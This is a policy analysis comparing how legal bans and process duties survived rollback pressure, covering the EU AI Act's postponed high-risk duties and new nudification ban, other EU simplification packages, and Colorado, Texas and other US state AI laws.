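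The new bans apply to both developers and users, Heinz and Batista Cabanas (2026) reported after the May deal in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*. Makers of undressing apps face an outright ban, while providers of general image generators are judged on whether they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators explained that test in recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law.

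A company that sells an image generator for advertising, for example, must first ask whether users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without significant technical changes to the system. If so, it needs safeguards that are reasonable for that system and adequate to stop the images; otherwise, the ban does not apply. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company must also account for known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around its filters.

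After release, a provider that sees or receives reports of users getting past the filters must take corrective measures. The recital allows for how the provider distributed the system, since one that has published its model openly can do less about copies already in circulation. A provider whose product is meant for making sexual images with the subject's agreement also needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

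In practice, a general provider would have to assess risks, test its safeguards, keep evidence of the results and monitor for misuse. A provider of a high-risk system will have to do much the same from December 2027.

The rule for users is closer to a plain ban, although it binds only organisations and people who use AI in their work, because the Act exempts personal use. A magazine that has a chatbot make a realistic nude picture of an actress without her consent breaks the law, even if the chatbot's maker has complied with it. A designer who uses a badly protected generator to draw landscapes, or whose request produces a prohibited image by accident, does not break it. A private person who makes a nude picture of a colleague without consent falls outside this ban but may be breaking criminal law. The rule on non-consensual images also excludes cartoons and harmless edits to existing intimate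 pictures, such as changing the background.

The safeguards test weakens the argument that bans survive because they are simple. It is a legal standard whose content is left partly to regulators and courts, and the meaning of "state of the art" will change with technology. A later government could also soften the test by accepting weaker safeguards in its guidelines, while leaving the word "prohibited" in place. This makes the new bans partly adjustable, like a process duty, but only for companies whose products have other purposes.

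### Late standards as the official reason

The legislators said they postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready. They argued that applying the duties in August 2026 would have raised costs sharply and put the duties themselves at risk.

The wait for standards explains much of the pattern, since the rules that depended on standards were postponed and those that kept their dates did not need them. It explains less well the dates that legislators chose. Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have taken effect before December 2027 if standards had been ready early enough. The Council and Parliament fixed the latest dates the plan allowed, which gave firms certainty but removed any chance of an earlier start.

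The new bans also fit this explanation poorly. They began on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendments entered into force. The European Commission published draft guidelines on them that day, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. General providers thus had to meet an open-ended test before final guidance existed, although legislators had treated missing guidance as grounds for delay elsewhere. Legislators could reply that one narrow harm is easier to prepare for than the whole list of high-risk requirements, and that many providers already filter sexual images. Even so, they accepted more legal uncertainty where the harm was vivid.

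The amendments left the postponed duties dependent on work by others. The Commission must request new standards that combine AI rules with product rules. It must also publish guidelines on overlapping requirements by 1 August 2027, decide by 2 August which overlapping duties to limit, and issue guidance on monitoring by 2 September. The first high-risk duties begin three months later. If this work runs late, firms can repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

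### Who asked for what

Niestadt's briefing surveys the lobbying on the proposal, and the final text shows what each group obtained.

| Group | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028; twelve extra months to mark content | Both dates; four months |
| Connect Europe and GSMA, for telecoms firms | High-risk duties a year after standards; lighter literacy and registration rules | Fixed dates; literacy weakened; registration shortened |
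| SMEunited, for small firms | Dates tied to standards and guidance | Fixed dates |
| Business groups in a joint letter of March 2026 | Sector law to govern AI in regulated products | Granted for machinery only |
| BEUC, for consumers | Keep the literacy and registration duties; no delay | Literacy weakened; registration shortened; delay |
| EU data protection authorities | Keep the literacy and registration duties; strict limits on sensitive data | Literacy weakened; registration shortened; limits largely granted |

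CCIA Europe got exactly the dates it wanted, but the Commission's proposal already included them as the latest possible dates, so the outcome is weak evidence of its influence. The evidence of pressure is clearer for the machinery exemption, which EDRi and its allies describe as the main point of dispute in the final talks. They attribute the result partly to the German government.

The Commission tried to abolish registration even though the savings would have been negligible and campaigners, consumer groups and data protection authorities all defended it. This suggests that a paperwork duty can become a target for burden cutting even when it costs little. The Council and Parliament restored registration in shorter form. The outcome partly fits both the form explanation, which predicts that such a duty is vulnerable, and the selection explanation, which predicts that it lasts.

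None of the industry requests in Niestadt's survey concerned the eight original bans, although the survey does not claim to be complete. Perhaps the bans cost these companies too little to justify a campaign, as the selection explanation implies. They may also have thought that no politician would agree to legalise social scoring. The lack of requests is consistent with either motive.

### The objections, and the Commission's case

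EDRi and its allies urged Parliament to reject the whole omnibus. They wanted the Commission to deal with late standards through guidance and better-funded authorities, without reopening the law. They also objected that the Commission had relied on discussions with industry and made too little use of the Act's advisory forum. The groups argued that if companies can reopen a law before it applies, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena".

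A complex duty needs a long period between adoption and application, and opponents can use that period to lobby for changes. The first bans applied six months after the Act entered into force, while the high-risk duties still did not apply almost two years after it.

In its November proposal, made before most of this criticism, the Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternative options that an impact assessment could usefully compare. It expected the law's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, since neither the systems covered nor the main requirements would change. It also cited its consultations, which had drawn 718 responses in the spring of 2025 and 513 in the autumn.

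The claim about alternatives is hard to accept, because the Council and Parliament found one within four months when they chose fixed dates over movable ones. The claim about rights is stronger for the postponement, which left the substance of the duties in place, than for registration, where the Commission proposed to remove a public record. It also covers only the Commission's draft and not the exemption for machinery, which came later.

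Campaigners were more divided about the new bans. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April 2026 brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban on sexual deepfakes as long as it spared legitimate uses. Two months later AlgorithmWatch signed the joint paper with EDRi, whose signatories accept that the harm is severe but consider the ban rushed and possibly too broad. They fear that providers will filter too much and remove lawful material, including consensual adult content and information on sexual health. They also note that the Act already lets the Commission propose new bans after an annual review, with proper consultation. Legislators replied in a recital that the spread of such systems since 2024 had made an amendment necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later defended a ban over lighter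 rules, saying that removing images afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

EDRi warned in *AI Omnibus deal* that a "headline ban" should not distract from the delays. If legislators added the ban partly to make the cuts easier to defend, then extending the bans and postponing the duties were parts of one bargain, and they are not independent evidence about how each kind of rule fares. The Commission had designed the package without a ban, which is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. The ban did not win over EDRi, and Raposo, who thinks the high-risk duties are excessive, was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. Parliament's final vote covered the cuts and the ban together, so the 423 votes in favour are not a measure of support for either one alone.

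## Other EU rollbacks: supply chains, deforestation and chemicals

White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* counts the AI omnibus among ten simplification packages that the European Commission proposed in 2025. Others cut rules on company reporting, supply chains and chemicals, and legislators also amended a law on deforestation. Legislators extended the AI Act's bans while postponing its high-risk duties. Outside the Act, they postponed one ban for longer than any of those duties and loosened another ban.

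The position in early December 2026 was:

| Rule | Form | Start date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability reporting | Process duty | Some large firms already report | Cut to firms with over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover |
| Supply-chain due diligence | Process duty | Postponed twice, to July 2029 | Cut to firms with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Products of forced labour | Ban | 14 December 2027, unchanged | All firms and products, unchanged |
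| Products of deforestation | Ban, enforced through a process duty | Postponed twice, to 30 December 2026 for larger firms | Printed products removed |
| New chemical labelling rules | Disclosure duty | Postponed twice, to 1 January 2030 | Format rules eased |
| Carcinogens and similar substances in cosmetics | Ban with exceptions | In force | Longer phase-outs, no broad new exemption |

### Forced labour and the duty to look for it

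Several recent EU laws address abuse in supply chains. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to check their suppliers for harm to people and the environment, and to act on what they find. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish their environmental and social impacts and have the figures independently checked. The Forced Labour Regulation, also from 2024, instead bans the sale or export of any product made with forced labour.

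The Commission proposed cutting back the two directives in February 2025. Legislators first passed a "stop-the-clock" directive that postponed some requirements (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*, 2026). They then changed the requirements themselves in a second directive, which entered into force on 18 March 2026.

The reporting duty used to apply to listed companies and to any company that met two of three tests: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in assets, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. It now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, as Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains. A retailer with 3,000 employees and €400 million in turnover no longer has to report.

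Legislators also reduced what the remaining companies must disclose. They dropped the planned standards for individual sectors and let firms withhold more information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. The body that drafts the general standards proposed deleting over 60% of the data points.

Some companies were already reporting when the cuts came. Janknecht's *EU Omnibus I Finalized* reports that large public-interest entities with more than 500 employees have had to report since the 2024 financial year and remain covered through 2026. Those below the new thresholds then drop out. Being in force did not protect the reporting duty or the AI literacy duty, although only a small share of the firms that the reporting duty would have covered had already paid to comply.

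The due-diligence directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Legislators also gave governments another year to write the directive into national law and deleted a clause that could have led to its extension to financial services (CMS, *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*, 2026).

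The forced-labour ban kept its start date and scope. It covers every product and every firm active in the EU, with no minimum size, according to Jones Day's *EU Forced Labor Guidelines* (2026). In August the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still gave the start date as 14 December 2027, as in the original regulation. For example, a clothing importer with 2,000 employees and €500 million in turnover no longer has to examine its suppliers under the due-diligence directive, but from December 2027 it will be banned from selling shirts made with forced labour.

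This outcome fits the form explanation, since neither the ban nor the due-diligence duty applied when the cuts came, and legislators postponed only the duty. However, the two rules also differ in cost. A due-diligence duty requires every firm it covers to spend money every year, while a ban enforced through investigations costs most firms little until an authority suspects them. Few companies would openly ask for the right to sell goods made with forced labour, and organised groups support the ban. In AK EUROPA's *Joint letter forced labour portal and implementation guidance*, Austria's Chamber of Labour, trade unions and civil society groups asked the Commission to strengthen its guidance on the ban.

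The ban may also bring back part of the duty that legislators cut, because a company that never checks its suppliers cannot know whether it is complying. The Commission published its guidelines on 26 June 2026, twelve days after the deadline. The guidelines are not binding and do not formally create a due-diligence duty, but Jones Day asks in its subtitle whether they amount to "Mandatory Due Diligence in Disguise". If small firms see them that way, the ban could face the same complaints about paperwork that damaged the directives.

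### A ban that waited for an IT system

The Deforestation Regulation of 2023 combines a ban with a process duty. It bans companies from selling goods such as beef, palm oil and wood in the EU, or exporting them from it, if the goods come from recently deforested land. It also requires companies to trace the goods and file an electronic due-diligence statement. A coffee importer whose beans come from an old plantation still breaks the law if nobody has filed a statement for them.

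Legislators have twice postponed the whole EU Deforestation Regulation by a year. The deadline for large firms has moved from 30 December 2024 to 30 December 2026, and the smallest firms have until 30 June 2027. The two-year delay for large firms is longer than the sixteen-month delay for high-risk AI.

The official reasons for the second delay were a smooth transition and time to improve the IT system that receives the statements, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*. National authorities must also share information about serious failures in that system before the law applies, according to Linklaters' *EU changes to Deforestation Regulation reach the finish line*. Neither official reason concerned whether shops should sell goods from cleared land, but the ban could not start without the statements, so a paperwork problem delayed both.

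Legislators could have started the ban on time and postponed only the statements. Authorities would then have investigated suspicious goods, as they will under the forced-labour law. Enforcement would have been weaker, since it is hard to trace soya to a particular field without the importer's records. The comparison still suggests that a ban is more likely to be delayed when it relies on a process duty.

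The IT system does not explain all the changes. In December 2025 legislators also removed books, newspapers and other printed products from the list of covered goods, on the grounds that they carry little risk of deforestation, as Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025) reports. Removing a product narrows the ban as well as the duty. The Commission adopted further measures on the list in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

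The duty also became lighter for the firms it still covers. Companies that buy goods that already have a statement no longer file their own, but they must keep a record and pass the information on, according to BPMA's *EUDR May 2026 Updates* (2026). 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026* (2026), a post on a corporate news site, puts the fall in compliance costs at 75%. That figure is at best a rough guide, because it comes from a certification company with services to sell.

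Legislators had ordered the Commission to review the regulation by the end of April 2026 and to propose amendments if appropriate. According to World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026), the Commission published its review on 4 May and left the core legal text unchanged, which ended months of speculation about late revisions. Condon (2026) reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* that, by September, a briefing for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt that the law would start on schedule. In late October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that large palm oil companies risked violating the law.

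### Chemical labels, delayed and then rewritten

EU law requires firms to classify hazardous chemicals and warn buyers on the label. A revision adopted in October 2024 set new rules for label formats, advertising, online sales and fuel pumps, some due to start in July 2026 and the rest in January 2027 (Vimal 2025, *EU postpones chemical labelling rules*). In November 2025 legislators postponed them to January 2028 through Regulation 2025/2439. Seven months later they agreed on a further delay to January 2030, so the rules will start three to three and a half years late.

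They also used the time to rewrite the rules, replacing most of the detailed specifications with general readability criteria but keeping a minimum letter size for consumer products. For containers of 10 millilitres or less, suppliers may move some information to a digital label, but not the hazard symbols. EDRi had feared a similar second round of lawmaking for the AI Act.

It can be hard to tell whether legislators have weakened a duty. For example, suppliers will have fifteen months to update their labels when a substance receives a more severe hazard classification. The Council of the EU's *Chemicals* describes this as a longer transition that reduces costs for industry. The European Parliament's *Chemicals* describes the same deadline as a response to possible public health concerns, because the Commission had proposed only that suppliers act "without undue delay".

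### A ban under direct pressure

The cosmetics part of the chemicals package is a stronger test because the Commission proposed to loosen a ban already in force. EU law bans cosmetic ingredients classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction unless the Commission grants an exemption. In July 2025 the Commission proposed exempting substances that are hazardous only when swallowed or inhaled. The argument for this is that an ingredient that is dangerous to inhale may be harmless in a face cream, but it is weaker for lipstick, some of which people swallow, and for hairspray, which they can inhale.

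The Council rejected the exemption, and a parliamentary committee also opposed it in April 2026, as National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) reported. The Commission kept defending its proposal after both institutions had opposed it, according to *EU Commission sidelined on full carcinogens` ban in cosmetics* by HEJSupport, a health and environment group. The final text does not include the exemption.

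Legislators did give manufacturers more time. A ban now takes effect 18 months after the EU classifies a substance. The new phase-out periods come on top of those 18 months, as the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU indgår aftale om sundhedsskadelige stoffer i kosmetik* (2026) explains. For a firm that does not seek an exemption, the limits in months after classification are:

| | Last new stock placed on the market | Last sale in shops |
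|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 18 | 18 |
| Commission's proposal | 30 | 42 |
| Final text | 24 | 30 |

Firms that apply for an exemption can get more time, because the phase-out does not start until the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, shops can go on selling the product for another 36 months when the reason is that a suitable alternative exists, or nine months when the reason is safety. The deal's phase-out is slower than under the current rules, though faster than the Commission wanted, as Parliament said.

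The changes have passed their final votes. Parliament approved them on 22 October by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions, according to Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported that the Council followed on 19 November and that the law should be published before the end of the year.

Here, unlike with the AI Act's original bans, companies with products at stake lobbied over the terms of a ban. Industrieverband Körperpflege- und Waschmittel, the German association for cosmetics and detergents, sent officials a 23-page comparison of the competing texts, with the European industry's preferred compromise in the last column. As the theory of blame avoidance predicts, legislators refused a concession that opponents could describe as allowing carcinogens in cosmetics, but granted one on deadlines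 that few shoppers would notice. When a ban comes with phase-outs and exemptions, legislators can adjust those parts.

The same law also contains a process duty that requires companies to notify the Commission six months before they sell a cosmetic containing nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles. The Commission proposed to drop advance notification. Legislators kept it but removed the six-month wait.

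A ban and a duty in the same law were both in force, came under the same pressure, and survived in weaker form. This fits the timing explanation. It also fits the selection explanation if the two rules were about equally costly and popular, which nobody seems to have measured. It fits the form explanation least well, because the ban had no clear advantage over the duty.

### Different subjects, lobbies and dates

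These six laws add cases from outside technology, but the cases are not independent. The same Commission proposed most of the changes, and the same Parliament and national governments approved them within about a year, so a shift in the political majority would have affected all of them together. The comparison also depends on which laws are included. Adding the EU's 2035 target for car emissions, which threatens a large industry's main product, would make bans look less secure.

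The opponents differed too. Reporting duties imposed annual costs on firms in every sector, which gave business associations a shared reason to oppose them. The deforestation law affected farmers and traders outside the EU as well as importers within it. The cosmetics dispute involved one industry, and the industry's opponents could appeal to the fear of cancer. Any of these differences could have influenced the result as much as the form of the rule did.

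While cutting other rules to simplify EU law, legislators added process duties as well as the AI Act's new bans. In December 2025 the Council gave final approval to new detergent rules, which ban animal testing but also require a digital product passport and more information on labels.

The forced-labour ban is the best evidence here for the strength of bans, but it does not apply for another year, and EU legislators often postpone rules much closer to the deadline than that. The AI delay came less than a week before the deadline, and the second deforestation delay became law in the same month that large firms were supposed to start complying. The new labelling rules were first delayed about seven months ahead, a point the forced-labour ban will reach in May 2027.

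## US state AI laws rewritten under pressure

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most American rules for AI companies come from the states. Legislators in Colorado and Texas started with duties on "high-risk" systems and dropped most of them under pressure from industry and then from the Trump administration. Texas's first bill also included a list of bans, so it is the better test of whether bans survive pressure that removes duties.

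### Colorado's act, repealed before it began

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered systems that influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Companies that built or used these systems had a duty of care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended bias against groups such as ethnic minorities. They also had to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' impact and notify consumers and the state attorney general.

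Governor Jared Polis signed the act but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he set up a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The act was due to start in February 2026. Ferraro and Saber (2025) report in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that in May 2025 Polis and other state leaders publicly asked legislators for a delay. The start moved to 30 June 2026.

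Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's AI act on 9 April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the federal government took xAI's side two weeks later, the first time it had joined a case against a state's AI rules. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

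Colorado offered little resistance to the lawsuit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general, Weiser, as already sceptical of the act. The state and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, which the court did on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order also covers any law that replaces the act and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

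Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. Both houses approved it by overwhelming majorities.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, kept notices and appeals but dropped the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. For example, a bank that uses a scoring tool to decide on loans must tell applicants that it does so. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". But the bank no longer has to check in advance whether the tool turns down one ethnic group more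 often than another.

Developers must still describe a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the companies that use it, and both must keep records for three years. Legislators also added a small ban on contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discrimination.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its results. This is partly right. The law covers job applicants and employees as well as consumers, treats a much worse price as an adverse outcome along with a refusal, and gives real rights to people who suspect an unfair decision. However, it protects against discrimination much less than the law it replaced, because those rights depend on each person noticing and complaining, and a single refused applicant can't see a pattern across thousands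 of decisions.

The 2024 act failed all four tests of durability and never applied to any firm, which fits the timing explanation well. The replacement is not secure either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the attorney general's deadline for rules explaining what companies must disclose. Business groups have complained about the tight window, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

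Colorado also shows how easily researchers can miscount bans and duties. The Justice Department's announcement said the state's 2024 act "prohibits" algorithmic discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out the act as a ban, although Colorado had already repealed it. A researcher who relied on these descriptions would record a repealed ban, although the act's operative provisions imposed a process duty.

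### Texas kept the bans and shrank them

The first Texas bill, House Bill 1709, combined duties like Colorado's with six bans that applied to private companies as well as the state. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), a copy of the bill in a database of AI legislation, sets out the duties. Companies using high-risk systems would have had to assess the systems' impact every year and within 90 days of a major change, have a risk policy, and tell consumers which factors went into an important decision. Small businesses would have been exempt.

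Governor Greg Abbott signed a different bill, House Bill 149, on 22 June 2025. It took effect in January 2026 as the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). The new law dropped the assessments, risk policies and duty of care. It still banned certain uses, but none of the six earlier bans survived intact.

| Subject | First bill, December 2024 | Law signed in June 2025 |
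|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Banned if it aimed at, or had the effect of, distorting people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm | Banned only if it intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime |
| Illegal sexual images | Any system "capable of producing" them | Only systems made or distributed with that "sole intent" |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government only |
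| Identifying people from scraped images | Banned for everyone | Banned for government only, if done without consent and in breach of a legal right |
| Inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | Banned | No ban |
| Exploiting traits such as age or disability to cause harm | Banned for race, disability, age and several others | No ban |

Texas's first bill would have forbidden a large letting company from giving prospective tenants a social score based on their behaviour online. The 2025 act does not, because its ban on social scoring applies only to public bodies. An older Texas law still requires private firms to get consent before they capture biometric data such as face geometry for commercial use. The 2025 act exempts most AI training from that law, unless the system is for identifying particular people.

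The provision on sexual images changed just as much. Almost any general image generator might have violated the first bill, since few developers could prove that their product could not make an illegal picture. Under the law as passed, even the maker of an undressing app could argue that the app has some other use. The law also does not hold developers liable when someone else uses their system in a prohibited way. The European Union's 2026 ban, which includes a safeguards test, falls between the two versions in strictness.

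Legislators also wrote new bans. One forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. This ban covers only conduct that already breaks state or federal law, so it adds very little to firms' obligations. Another covers systems made solely to infringe constitutional rights, and a third covers chatbots that imitate children in sexual conversations.

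The Texas law shows that legislators can quietly weaken a ban as easily as they can raise a reporting threshold. Its ban on sexual deepfakes remains on the statute book, but the words "sole intent" exclude most of the companies it could have reached, and few voters would notice the difference.

Unlike the bill, the final law doesn't exempt small businesses. But it gives every firm 60 days, up from 30, to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the attorney general can't seek a penalty over a system nobody has deployed. Ferraro and Saber expect many companies to face inquiries and few to be punished.

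Some of the dropped duties returned as conditions of a legal defence. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review is not liable if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A single consumer complaint also allows the attorney general to demand information about a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards. Ferraro and Saber therefore advise companies to adopt a framework and document that they follow it. A cautious firm may end up with much the same paperwork as under the dropped duties, although the law does not require firms to produce it.

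Texas legislators made their cuts before enactment, so the bill's history shows which bans they considered and then dropped or narrowed. These were mostly the bans that could have burdened private companies. The remaining bans either bind the government or forbid things that few firms would admit to wanting. Someone who later counted the rules in force would find several Texas bans and no Texas impact assessments, and might attribute the difference to the form of the rule rather than to this earlier selection.

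Whether a rule was a ban or a process duty did have some influence. Legislators could have kept a narrow duty, such as a short assessment for the largest firms, but they kept bans instead. They also required companies in the state's new testing programme, which lifts some other rules, to keep obeying the core bans. It is easier to reduce the cost of complying with a ban to almost nothing than to do the same for an assessment, because even a short form takes someone time to fill in.

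When Abbott signed the bill, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and states that ignored it would have lost federal funds. He wrote in his signing message that he was approving the bill because the outcome in Congress was unclear, and that he would tell agencies to protect the funding if the moratorium passed. The Senate later rejected the moratorium.

### What other states passed

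Colorado and Texas are part of a wider retreat from broad duties. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI companies. By October 2025, 20 had become law or were awaiting a governor's decision. About 11% of the bills dealt with high-risk or automated decisions, and 19 of those never moved past introduction. No state enacted a new stand-alone law like Colorado's.

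Bills of this kind tended to lose their duties as they moved through the legislature. Connecticut's Senate started with a broad high-risk bill but passed a version mainly about transparency, which still did not become law. Virginia's legislature passed a broad bill, but the governor vetoed it. Disclosure requirements did better. Eight of the year's laws and regulations require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or are subject to its decisions.

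The retreat went further in 2026. States enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states enacting any fell from 39 to 29, according to New York University's Center on Technology Policy (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Brennen, who directs the center, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado as the main example.

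AI bills on other subjects fared better. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or romantic partners, and enacted 14. Of the states that enacted them, eight were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. At least six new laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Connecticut's latest AI law, in effect since October, requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills.

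The chatbot laws complicate the claim that bans do better than duties. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025, which require operators to warn users that a chatbot is not human and to address dangers such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. These disclosure and process duties spread in the same months that Colorado repealed its duty of care. Duties on developers of the most capable models also advanced in a few states.

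Bans that would have imposed heavy burdens could also fail at the bargaining stage. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it. A Colorado bill would have prohibited government bodies from using historical location data from automated number-plate readers. Legislators shelved it along with two other bills that would have restricted police access to data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Texas could ban social scoring by government without upsetting any agency known to rely on it, whereas police forces use number-plate records.

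These counts are limited evidence of whether bans survive better than duties. Neither separates the two, and both record the laws legislators passed without tracking which ones later survived. New York University's total for 2025 is 159 laws and the Future of Privacy Forum's is 20 because the two organisations count different things. The forum leaves out changes to criminal law, where states often put bans on sexual deepfakes, so it probably undercounts bans.

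### Two ways to regulate AI therapy

States have used both bans and process duties to regulate AI in mental health. In 2025, Illinois banned anyone from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional and limited licensed therapists to using AI for "supplementary support". That same year, Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required suppliers to tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine. Utah suppliers that maintain a policy for governing their chatbot gain a legal defence.

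Both bills passed, so a bill's form did not determine whether a state could legislate. The Illinois ban still creates compliance work. Gluck and colleagues point out that therapists must obtain consent for some uses and will probably need records to prove it, although the law does not require them. Developers of general chatbots may need safeguards to stop their products acting as therapists. The ban also resembles a licensing rule, since a licensed person may do some of what a company alone may not.

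Licensed therapists have clear reasons to support the Illinois rule, which protects them from a cheap competitor and addresses their professional concerns about patients. In Yandle's terms, they can be both Baptists and bootleggers. Most of the health laws that Gluck and colleagues reviewed similarly prohibit AI from diagnosing patients on its own or replacing human providers. These bans may well last, but the support of an organised profession would be part of the reason, and the same profession could also defend a duty to have a clinician review each case.

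### How federal pressure chose its targets

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order created a litigation task force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Judging state laws by the burden they impose should disadvantage process duties more than bans. But the order also listed subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data centre infrastructure. That list protects a child safety law whether it bans something or requires an age check or a warning.

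States passed 14 chatbot laws and 28 data centre laws in the following half-year. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have reduced the order's chilling effect on those subjects, but he expects both would have attracted attention anyway. He finds no simple pattern in which states held back. By July, 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. States that legislated did not clearly differ from the rest in how much broadband money they had at stake.

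The same administration, though it wanted fewer AI rules, supported both a federal ban and a process duty on a subject it cared about. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires platforms to provide a way to report such images and to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

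Two lawsuits by xAI sharpen the contrast. The company sued Colorado and also challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI "nudification", with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the Minnesota law restricts free speech, and the state replied that it is narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August 2026. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it, so Minnesota can enforce it while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

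The ruling is weak evidence on whether the ban is constitutional. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of nearly three months in suing and did not assess its chances of winning, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company appealed the same day. The state and federal governments acted differently than they did in Colorado. Minnesota's attorney general fought the case, whereas Colorado's agreed to a pause, and the tracker's timeline for Minnesota lists no federal intervention. A state official has much more to lose by giving way on a ban on fake nude pictures than on a requirement for impact assessments.

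### Subject matter against form

Sorting the American cases by both subject and form gives a rough comparison.

| | Sexual images and child safety | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | Take It Down Act's criminal ban enacted; Minnesota's ban in force | Texas bans intentional discrimination only |
| **Duty** | Take It Down Act's removal duty enacted; 14 chatbot laws enacted in half a year | Colorado repealed its duty of care before it started; Texas dropped a similar duty from its bill |

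Bans and process duties both did well on sexual images and child safety, and both shrank on discrimination, which suggests that form was not the main influence. The Texas ban leaves out responsibility for unintended differences between groups, which the Justice Department later attacked in Colorado's law. That objection was to the content of the rule, and it would have applied just as strongly to a ban on unintentional discrimination.

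Colorado's duty was more expensive than a warning that a chatbot is not human, so cost could explain part of the gap between the two columns. Most of the chatbot laws are also too new to have faced a serious repeal attempt. A costly duty on a protected subject would be a better test. In July 2026, California legislators were considering one, a bill to require risk assessments before companies release companion chatbots.

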